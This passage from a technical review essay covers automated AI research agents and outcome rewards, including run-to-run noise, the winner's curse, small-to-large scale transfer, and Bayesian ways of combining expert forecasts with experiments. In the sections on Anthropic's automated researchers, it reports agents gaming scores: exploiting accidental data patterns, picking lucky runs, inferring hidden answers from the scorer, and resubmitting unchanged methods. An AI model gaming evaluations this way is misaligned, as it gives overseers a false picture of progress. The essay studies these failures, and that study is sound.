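| Best human entry | – | 1,371 |

Reusing earlier solutions helped most, and without it no training objective made much difference. With reuse, training on the average reward made the kernel 4% faster than no training, while the full entropic method made it 42% faster. Each result appears to come from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

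The method also improved the best known bounds on two mathematical problems, using an open model and about $500 of computing per problem. It did not improve a third bound, and in a second kernel competition it did not beat the best human entry. The organizers who reviewed the winning kernel said its strategy resembled those of the best human solutions but was carried out better.

Rewarding the best result has two drawbacks. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that learning to maximize the best of $K$ attempts is $K$ times more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning, which matters a great deal when each attempt is an experiment. Rewarding the maximum also favours lucky runs, a small problem for a mathematical bound that anyone can check exactly but a larger one for a training run whose score varies between repetitions.

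### Keeping the range of methods wide

An ideator trained for the best result can still give up on a direction too soon, because a poor first version of a good idea gets a low reward. To counter this, *CURIO* (Feng, Yu et al., 2026) added a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover. A small network learns to predict how the ideator's internal state will change as it writes, and the ideator gets a bonus for unusual word choices that make this prediction fail. Averaged over three runs, the bonus improved results on five of six mathematical problems and matched the best known result on the sixth. The ideator's programs also became more varied, although Feng and colleagues caution that code with a different structure may not contain different ideas.

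*REI* shows that variety in an ideator's wording can be a poor guide to variety in its methods. Its ideator learned from the history of software repositories, which record engineers' changes and what happened afterwards. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the ideator with scores from a verifier, a judge trained on those outcomes. During this training, measures of the variety of wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of the variety of methods changed by 18% to 29%. An ideator can propose the same change many times in different words, which may be why Si and colleagues' word-based penalty did so little.

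More accurate feedback made the proposals less diverse. With verifiers that ranked 55%, 67% and 83% of pairs correctly, the most common family of methods made up 49%, 59% and 63% of proposals, respectively. A good verifier correctly ranks the family that currently gives the best results above the others, so reinforcement learning trains the model to propose that family more and more often. Reducing noise in the rewards therefore won't prevent diversity collapse on its own.

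*REI*'s remedy adjusts the reward for the type of method:

$$\tilde{R}_i = R_i - \lambda\, s\, \varphi(c_i)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of rewards in the group, $\varphi(c_i)$ is how many standard deviations the idea's family usually scores above the average family, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If a family usually scores one standard deviation above average, $s$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, each idea from that family loses 0.1, except that the best idea from each family in the group keeps its full reward. This reduces the ideator's reward for writing a fifth variation on a popular method but still lets it earn a high reward for an excellent one.

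### Anthropic's automated researchers

Si and colleagues' ideator writes an idea and then receives a number. A research agent can also read the logs, find out why a run failed and try again. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this freedom to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic. The agents worked in parallel, sharing findings and code, on Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels.

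Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Their best method recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model access.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The researchers tuned published methods, while the agents started with those methods and could invent others. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring system. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. People use validation sets to choose between methods, so the winner's score on them is too high.

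The agents also found ways to raise scores without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, selected lucky runs, and used the scoring system's responses to work out some of the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked the old ones, the agents found new ones. The researchers used the chat dataset for the main experiment because it was the hardest to game.

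Wen and colleagues also compared a team whose agents each started from a different, loosely worded research direction with a team without assigned directions. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score, though the comparison included only one team of each kind. The agents in the other team soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own labels. Reinforcement learning can't have caused this convergence during the project, because the agents' weights never changed. Copies of one model tend to have the same first ideas, and reading about each other's successes may make their ideas even more similar.

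The discovered methods transferred only partly. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to new datasets in mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both datasets, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. They then tested a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with another of the stronger methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap. It raised the score by half a point, which is within random variation. They suspect they had not drawn out the large model's knowledge well enough, so a better adaptation might still work.

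### Against 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave similar agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, the more practical task of training small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and following hidden instructions. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method could train a model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and Chen and colleagues then scored it on three to five safety benchmarks.

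On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark, 0.6 on another and none on a third scores zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

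For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas. The researchers had 2.5 years of experience on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten behaviours. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Model access for an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

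The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but saw no results, whereas the agents could learn from every experiment. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the researchers.

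Those hours say something about taste. If the agents had had better taste than the researchers, their first proposals should have beaten the best of the four or so human ideas per behaviour. Instead they typically needed many attempts, perhaps twenty or more if they worked at an even pace. This is evidence that the agents won by experimenting, not by choosing better at the start. (Beating the best of several people with a first attempt is a demanding standard, and a comparison with the typical human idea would be fairer.)

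Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help either, which seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong project, where assigned directions helped. One possible reason is that the agents in the newer study already had enough directions from the literature survey they all shared at the start. They were also free to abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

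A narrow range of methods didn't prevent progress either. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power seeking, 95% used some form of preference training. Scores kept improving while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly. Concentrating on one family of methods does little harm if that family contains good ones, but it limits results when the best method lies outside the family. We can't tell from these runs how often that happened.

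The results generalized better than those of the weak-to-strong project. The top method for each behaviour also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

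In an early test at production scale, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 had optimized this same audit directly on the large model, the test shows that search can work at that scale, but not that discoveries on small models carry over.

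### Taste, or a good search of one problem?

Wen and colleagues write that if results alone define taste, it is debatable whether automated researchers need taste or only diversity. They give the example of an elegant probabilistic method that may do worse than simply training a model on its own answers, but a team that can try both doesn't need to know in advance which is better.

This argument depends on experiments being quick. Training runs in the weak-to-strong project took less than two hours, and at that speed diversity and fast feedback can replace taste. If a run took three months, nine agents could not try eleven families of methods, and someone would need taste to choose which ones to try.

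Some direct evidence also suggests that the agents lacked taste. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. Agents that worked from this pool did much worse than agents that developed their ideas as they went. The pool contained too many ideas of the same kind, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Wen and colleagues describe these as preliminary observations that they did not confirm at full scale. The agents seem to have been good at designing quick tests and responding to the results, which is a valuable research skill but distinct from taste.

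Most of these projects end without a model that has learned anything like research taste. The evolutionary search and both Anthropic projects never updated their models. TTT-Discover does update its model, but only to solve one problem, and isn't meant to produce a model that generalizes. Si and colleagues trained their ideator on a single prompt per problem and didn't test it on others. They also note that the best ideas may not work at a larger scale or on other datasets.

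Anthropic's transfer results are about training recipes, not the system that found them. A recipe that works on a new dataset is a good one, but its success doesn't show that the system would choose well on the next problem.

*REI* comes closest to testing the ideator. On the task it was trained on, reinforcement learning raised the average score of the ideator's ideas and the score of the best of eight. On a different task, the average fell slightly and the best of eight hardly changed. Although these scores come from the verifier rather than from measured results, they suggest that reinforcement taught the ideator which methods work on one task.

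In its own field, the same approach did much better. On an industrial recommender system, *REI*'s first proposal succeeded 69% of the time after engineers' usual tests, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. This looks more like taste, since the proposals came before the results, but knowing what has worked in one codebase is a narrow form of taste. The ideator had learned from the recorded history of that kind of system, and its first proposal succeeded 68% of the time even without the diversity correction.

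To test for broader taste, researchers could train an ideator on measured results from many problems, fix its weights, and give it new problems with no earlier results in the prompt. They would give an untrained copy the same problems, coding model and number of experiments. The coding model would have to be good enough to implement complicated ideas; otherwise the trained ideator could do better just by proposing simple ones.

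The number of experiments matters because training can raise the average while reducing the variety. Suppose that the untrained ideator's ideas follow a bell curve with an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that training raises the average to 1 but halves the spread. The best idea found would then have these expected values:

| Experiments allowed | Untrained ideator | Trained ideator |
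|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.62 |

The trained ideator is the better choice when a laboratory can run only a few experiments but the worse choice when it can run a hundred, so a test at only one number of experiments would not show the reversal.

If the trained ideator's first proposals are better on unfamiliar problems, it has learned something general about which ideas work. If they are better only on problems similar to its training, that would suggest it has learned about a particular field, as with *REI*. If its proposals are better only after it has seen several results, it has become better at searching. Even a clear success wouldn't show whether it can choose problems, because the tester supplies both the problem and the score. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, which describes an automated loop for research on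 walking robots, warns that such loops tend to make local refinements to their metric instead of testing the hypotheses behind the experiments.

Training data for such a test may soon be easier to get. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers' logs, unlike published papers, include every failed idea as well as the successful ones, and they suggest training future agents on these logs.

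## Noise, cost and scale in experimental rewards

Each entry in an automated researcher's log pairs an idea with a score, which depends on the idea's merit but also on luck, the quality of the code and the size of the test model. Some valuable work never gets a score.

### How many runs it takes to rank two ideas

A neural network starts training from random values and sees its data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so the same program gives a somewhat different result with a different seed.

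Suppose that idea A is better than idea B by $\delta$ points, and that repeated runs of either idea vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After $n$ runs of each, A has the higher average with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

If two ideas' average scores differ by 0.5 points and the standard deviation across runs is 1 point, running each idea once ranks them correctly about 64% of the time. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time takes 22 runs of each, or 44 experiments in total.

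| True gap, in standard deviations | Correct after one run of each | Runs of each needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 87 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 22 |
| 1 | 76% | 6 |
| 2 | 92% | 2 |

Published measurements of the variation between runs differ a lot. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a billion parameters three times each. For some training datasets, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points of accuracy on most tasks. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents designed further training for a model with 4 billion parameters. Most standard deviations fell between 1 and 3 points, but one was 6.9. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports standard deviations of at most 1.2 points for a method in which a model learns from its own answers.

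Small benchmarks add noise even without retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested each of nine models 20 times and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of its benchmarks has only 30 questions, so each is worth about 3 points. A bigger benchmark removes only some of the noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the sampling error from using 1,000 test questions was 3.4 points either way, but variation between training runs was about twice as large.

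*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows that results from a single seed can be misleading. In its main experiment, a new variant of GRPO beat the standard version by 1.0 point on first-attempt accuracy, but with two other seeds it was behind by 0.1 and 0.5 points. When the models had 256 attempts at each problem, however, the variant led with all three seeds.

Noise isn't always a serious obstacle. The two reinforcement learning methods in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) differed by about 2.2 points on average across six mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6, so comparing one run of each would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found language-model training largely stable.

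Prediction error is often a steadier measure than accuracy. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) estimates a standard deviation between runs of 0.0036 nats, the usual unit of prediction error. The best pre-training idea that Si and colleagues found by search reduced prediction error by 0.114 nats, about 30 times that standard deviation, though in a different setup. Noise matters more late in a search, when the remaining gains are small. The rules of one model-training contest, *Record submissions*, require a new record to beat the old one by 0.005 nats, with enough repeated runs to show this at the 1% significance level.

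### The best of many noisy scores

Choosing by a noisy score overrates the winner, just as choosing by a biased judge's score does. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. If the ideas' true values have a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $e$, the real share of the winner's measured lead over the average idea is

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $e = 1$, only 20% of the lead is real. The table compares ways of choosing among 100 such ideas. A perfect choice would have a true lead of 1.25 points.

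| Testing plan | Total runs | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 100 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| Two runs each | 200 | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| One run each, then choose among the top ten by ten new runs each | 200 | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| 22 runs each | 2,200 | 1.36 | 1.15 |

Repeating only the experiments for the top ten ideas gives most of the benefit of repeating them all, with less than a tenth of the compute. The new runs also give a less biased estimate of the winner's lead, because they don't include the luck that put an idea in the top ten.

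Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in Qwen language models that revised their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four revisions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang then scored the resulting instructions on 600 questions that had not been used in the loop. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

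After the first revision, only 4% to 39% of the loops' proposals were real improvements on the instructions they would replace. Stricter rules for accepting a revision, such as requiring the winner to succeed again on a second set of questions, did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. Hu and Tang suggest that a version with a lucky score is already hard to replace, which blocks bad revisions but could also block good ones.

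*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in a winner's estimated effect from the loss caused by picking the wrong option. An inflated score is harmless if the best idea still ranks first, but it becomes a problem when a developer has to decide whether the winner beats the existing method or deserves a larger test.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO, by contrast, averages over many ideas, so noise that is equally large for every idea mostly slows learning. In the example above, the ideator would need about five times as many runs as without noise. Noise is a bigger problem for objectives that favour the best attempt. Under the entropic objective that TTT-Discover uses, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ adds $\beta\sigma^2/2$ to the value of a type of idea. With $\beta = 10$ and rewards from 0 to 1, a method whose score varies by 0.05 between runs gets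 a bonus of 0.0125, equal to a real gain of 1.25 percentage points. A method whose score varies by 0.01 gets only 0.0005. An ideator could therefore learn to propose unstable methods.

### GPU-hours and expert hours

Each round of Si and colleagues' pre-training experiment tested 128 ideas, with 8 GPUs per idea for 25 minutes. If every run used its full budget, the 68 rounds took

$$128 \times 8 \times \frac{25}{60} \times 68 \approx 29{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

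Failed runs stop early, so the real total was lower. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 29,000 hours would cost about $73,000.

For comparison, each of the two PhD researchers in TIGER rated 2,000 ideas. At an assumed five minutes per idea, one researcher's ratings would take 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. They would cost $25,000 at $150 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's comparison of its agents with 28 safety researchers. These rough prices suggest that a few thousand expert labels can cost about as much as a small outcome-training run.

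A reward model trained on the labels can score new ideas with almost no compute, while an outcome reward needs another experiment for each idea. The 29,000 GPU-hours produced about 8,700 results, many of them for near-duplicate ideas.

More informative experiments also require more computation. Running every idea 22 times would raise the total to about 640,000 GPU-hours. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much data takes about 100 times as much computation, which would bring the original experiment to 2.9 million GPU-hours. An expert can read a proposal for a large experiment as quickly as a proposal for a small one.

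Experimental results may still be worth the extra cost, because expert labels are noisy too. Before discussion, the researchers who rated proposals for TASTE agreed only 53% of the time. By the formula used earlier for disagreement, each researcher would match the consensus about 62% of the time. This is close to the 64% accuracy of a single run when two ideas differ by half a standard deviation. Averaging more runs gives a better estimate of that experiment's true result, whereas adding experts only gives a better estimate of their consensus, which may be wrong.

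### When the code is at fault

Si and colleagues gave failed code a reward of zero, so training on their rewards doesn't teach a model to distinguish ideas that don't work from ideas that the coding model couldn't implement. They acknowledge that some promising ideas failed because the coding model couldn't implement them.

A developer could drop failed runs from the training data instead of scoring them as zero. But complicated ideas fail more often, so the model would learn mostly about simple ones. Retrying failed runs helps somewhat. If each attempt has a 42% chance of running and failures are independent, at least one of three attempts will run about 80% of the time. In practice, an idea that is hard to code will probably fail repeatedly for the same reason.

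Code that runs can still implement an idea poorly. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI systems independently code the same ideas many times for 31 classification tasks. The programs with the best scores scored about 0.4 points of accuracy higher than new programs for the same ideas, which suggests that part of their score came from the code rather than the idea. The size of this effect is uncertain, because this was a secondary comparison and none of the study's four primary tests was significant. Ning and colleagues also estimate that running each program with a second seed becomes a better choice than writing more versions once writing a program costs roughly 10 to 13 times as much as running it.

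An unfair test can also make a good idea look bad. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on 10,000 runs to try to train a small language model in fewer steps. The better agent lowered the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. But the agents often tested a new training algorithm without first readjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Prime Intellect suspects that they gave up on some good ideas as a result. One agent also stopped runs before the learning rate had finished its planned decrease, when much of the improvement may occur.

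Reading a run's files can reveal problems that don't show up in the final score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines 800 attempts at research tasks, sorts their failures into 45 patterns, and recommends scoring the files along with the final report. Scoring the files would make the reward more reliable, but it would again involve a judge's opinion.

### From small models to large ones

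Even a perfectly measured result applies only to the conditions of the test. Most tests use small models because large ones are too expensive. An outcome reward is therefore useful for improving large models only if ideas that work better at small scale tend to work better at large scale too.

Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small experiments predict results at larger scale for one kind of decision, the choice of training data. They trained 1,050 language models, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. This took about 820,000 GPU-hours. For about 80% of dataset pairs, the ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which dataset would do better at 1 billion. Each run at 150 million parameters used roughly 2% of the computation of a run at 1 billion.

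Under bell-curve assumptions, 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. Choosing the dataset that looks best at small scale would therefore give about four fifths of the gain from choosing the one that is actually best, with only 2% of the computation. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating the trend from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same amount of computation.

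The share of correct decisions varies greatly between benchmarks. Very small models were enough to predict the ranking on an easy science test, while one test of social reasoning was hard to predict at every size. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the difference with a ratio, the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark divided by the fluctuation in one model's score late in training. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of correct decisions. Neither the spread nor the fluctuation predicted that share well alone.

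Both studies found ways to improve small tests that need little extra compute. Small models fail almost every coding problem, so their accuracy gives no useful ranking. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, decisions on two coding benchmarks went from near chance to about 80% correct. Heineman and colleagues reduced noise by averaging scores from several points near the end of one training run, which requires no extra training.

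Small changes in the training settings can reverse a ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a dataset with a version from which they had removed more duplicate text. The original was better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. They explain such reversals with an approximation for how much one training step changes the test error:

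$$\Delta \approx -\eta\, a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, c$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a$ measures how well the step's direction suits the test, and $c$ measures the damage from taking too large a step. Suppose dataset A has $a = 1.0$ and $c = 4$, while B has $a = 0.9$ and $c = 1$. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the error by 0.0098 and B by 0.0090. At 0.1, B reduces it more, by 0.085 compared with 0.080 for A.

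Developers normally tune the settings of a large model to suit its data, so small tests should predict which dataset will be best after tuning. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual made small tests much better at this. Across 23 datasets, the correlation between the rankings from a model with 125 million parameters and those from tuned models with 1 billion rose above 0.95. The method can't evaluate ideas about the learning rate itself. The result suggests that the 80% in *DataDecide* may be optimistic, since *DataDecide* didn't tune its large models separately for each dataset.

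There is less evidence for other kinds of ideas. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent designed image classifiers. A technique that blends training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in a model with 5.8 million parameters but raised it by 0.77 points in a model with 22 million. The agent kept its old settings until a person told it to check them again. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of image instead of 10, so its size may not have caused the reversal.

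Large models also have far more than the 1 billion parameters used in these tests. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which small runs accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters that took 1,000 times as much computation. But it argues that small runs alone can't show whether such a prediction will hold, so developers still need some large experiments. In a less encouraging case, Anthropic's weak-to-strong method made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

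Repeating a small run gives a more precise estimate of how an idea performs at that size, but it can't correct for a difference in scale.

### Results that come late or have no metric

Si and colleagues' 68 rounds need at least 28 hours at 25 minutes per experiment. If each result took three months, 68 rounds would take 17 years. A system trained only on quick experiments will get little training on ideas whose benefits take years to appear.

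A short deadline can also favour the wrong idea within a field where experiments are quick. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes trying several training algorithms in a contest to train a small language model quickly. Some needed more than 1,500 steps to build up useful averages, which was too long for the contest. One had an average that covered tens of thousands of steps. These algorithms might do well in a longer run, but a reward based on contest results would teach an ideator to avoid them.

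*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about an AI system that proposes ranking models for a search engine. Short-term gains can reinforce directions that a human scientist would find uninteresting, while a more principled design gets no credit until someone develops it further.

Other work has no suitable metric at any time horizon. A new concept may let researchers ask better questions without raising any score. A careful null result may save many groups from trying a method that doesn't work, but it earns the same benchmark reward as any other idea that made no difference. Much safety research has this problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, Anthropic acknowledged that its weak-to-strong problem was unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are far harder to define and measure.

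One reply is to reward the information that an experiment provides. Bayesian surprise measures how far a result changes someone's beliefs, using the KL divergence between their beliefs before and after it. For a yes-or-no hypothesis whose probability moves from $p$ to $q$, the surprise in bits is

$$D = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A null result that lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 5% receives a reward of 0.71 bits, while a success that raises the probability from 95% to 99% receives only 0.04 bits. A benchmark reward would give the null result nothing.

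*AutoDiscovery* (2025) used changes in a language model's beliefs as the reward when searching for hypotheses to test. People found the resulting discoveries surprising more often than those from searches that rewarded the model's opinion of what was interesting or useful. But the system measured surprise against fixed beliefs, so it could earn a reward repeatedly for nearly the same discovery. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) updated the beliefs as evidence came in and changed the search to avoid repetition. Total surprise, measured against the updated beliefs, averaged about 31% higher across five fields than with the original search.

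Surprise has its own weaknesses as a reward. A poorly informed model will be surprised by things that every specialist knows, and an unexpected result may concern a question that nobody needs answered. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that beliefs based on a lot of data hardly change, so the measure can miss a rare but important anomaly. New concepts are also hard to reward this way, because someone has to state a hypothesis before a model can assign it a probability.

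## Combining expert judgment with experimental outcomes

Experts can judge an idea on any subject and at any scale, but they share biases that collecting more opinions doesn't remove. Experiments can expose those biases, but only for ideas that someone tests, and mostly on small models. A developer can combine the two by updating an expert's forecast as results arrive, by training an idea-generating model first on expert opinion and then on outcomes, or by letting a judge choose which ideas to test. These methods differ in how much of the experts' bias they leave in place.

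### Updating an expert's forecast

Suppose an expert predicts that a new method will raise a benchmark score by 1.0 point, with a standard deviation of 1. Repeated runs of the method also vary with a standard deviation of 1, and they average −0.5. Bayes' rule gives each source a weight equal to 1 divided by its variance. For a forecast $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and $n$ runs that average $\bar{y}$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the combined estimate is

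$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{m/\tau^2 + n\bar{y}/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}$$

After one run the estimate is $(1.0 - 0.5)/2 = +0.25$, so the method still looks worth pursuing. After four runs with the same average it is $(1.0 - 2.0)/5 = -0.2$. The effect of any bias in the forecast shrinks with the forecast's weight, which falls from 1/2 to 1/5. If the expert overrates elegant methods by 0.8 points, the combined estimate is 0.4 points too high after one run and 0.16 after four.

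The correction is much slower if the developer is too confident in the experts. Suppose ten experts all predict +1.0, and the developer treats their errors as independent, so that together they count as much as ten runs. After four runs averaging −0.5, the estimate is still +0.57, and it takes 20 such runs to reach zero. If the ten experts share a misconception, their forecasts may contain little more information than a single forecast.

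Past results can show how much weight the experts deserve. If their forecasts for elegant methods have been 0.8 points too high on average, the developer can subtract 0.8 from the next such forecast. The developer can make this correction even for ideas that are too expensive to test, provided that the earlier experiments included a fair sample of such ideas.

Experiments also have errors that repetition can't remove. Suppose the difference between the gain at full scale and the gain in a small test has a standard deviation of 1. Then even unlimited small runs get no more weight than the expert's opinion, and the estimate for full scale never falls below +0.25. The opinion should keep that weight only if the expert knows something about what happens at scale.

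### Refining an expert-trained ideator

Updating a forecast changes the estimate for one idea, whereas training changes how often an ideator proposes every kind of idea. A developer can first train the ideator on expert opinion, which gives it probabilities $\pi_0(x)$, and then continue with an outcome reward $r(x)$ and a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

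At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one idea to another must gain exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. This requires $r(x) - \beta \log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ to be the same for every idea, which gives

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The new probability is the old one multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The table shows what happens to an unconventional idea whose reward is 1 point higher than every other idea's.

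| Starting probability | After training, $\beta = 0.5$ | After training, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

A weak penalty lets training make a good unconventional idea much more likely, but it does the same for an idea with an inflated score. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward that is consistently 0.3 too high, perhaps because benchmark questions leaked into the training data, multiplies an idea's odds by 20.

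The expert stage can follow the same formula. If it started from a general-purpose model $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ and used an expert reward $E(x)$ with penalty strength $\beta_E$, the result of both stages is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{gen}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{E(x)}{\beta_E} + \frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The experts' opinion therefore remains a term in the sum however many experiments are run, because more experiments only improve the estimate of $r$. In a forecast, the opinion's weight would shrink as results accumulate. Suppose the general-purpose model proposes the unconventional idea 5% of the time and expert training lowers this to 1%. Outcome training at $\beta = 0.5$ then raises it to 7%, but the same outcome training without expert training first would have raised it from 5% to 28%.

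To reduce the experts' influence, a developer can lower $\beta$ or periodically replace $\pi_0$ with the current ideator. Training after each replacement applies the exponential again, so five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ have the same effect as one at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Can reinforcement escape the starting model?

A language model gives almost every text some probability, so the last row of the table rarely applies exactly. But a very low probability has much the same effect as zero, because the ideator has to write an idea before any experiment can reward it. In a run that tests 8,700 ideas, a one-in-a-million idea has less than a 1% chance of appearing.

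Researchers have argued since 2025 about how much this limits reinforcement learning, mostly using mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. They measure pass@$k$, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with one attempt but that their untrained versions overtook them with many. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems before training than after it, given 128 attempts each time. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

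*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which individual problems several models could solve before and after training. One was ProRL, whose developers trained it for unusually long to expand what it could solve. Within the allowed attempts, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain this imbalance.

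On a graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, although both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. Wu and colleagues also found a few tasks on which ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts they tried, so the starting model doesn't always limit what ProRL can solve.

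Coverage can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems, another solves the remaining 20%, and a model uses each half the time. It solves 50% of problems on the first attempt and nearly all within ten. If training makes it use the first strategy 95% of the time, it solves 77% on the first attempt but only 88% within ten. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, proves more generally that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any training that raises first-attempt success must make the model worse at some problem. The proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, so Liu's stronger claim that reinforcement learning can't expand the set of problems a model can solve follows partly from that assumption.

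Other studies suggest that reinforcement can go further if the model starts with some of the necessary skills:

- *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a model saw a limited number of fairly hard problems before reinforcement. Reinforcement then raised pass@128 on much longer problems by more than 22 points.
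- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement taught a model to chain together three to five sub-problems if it had already seen examples with two. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it could solve each sub-problem alone. The paper notes that another study did get a model to combine its skills through reinforcement.
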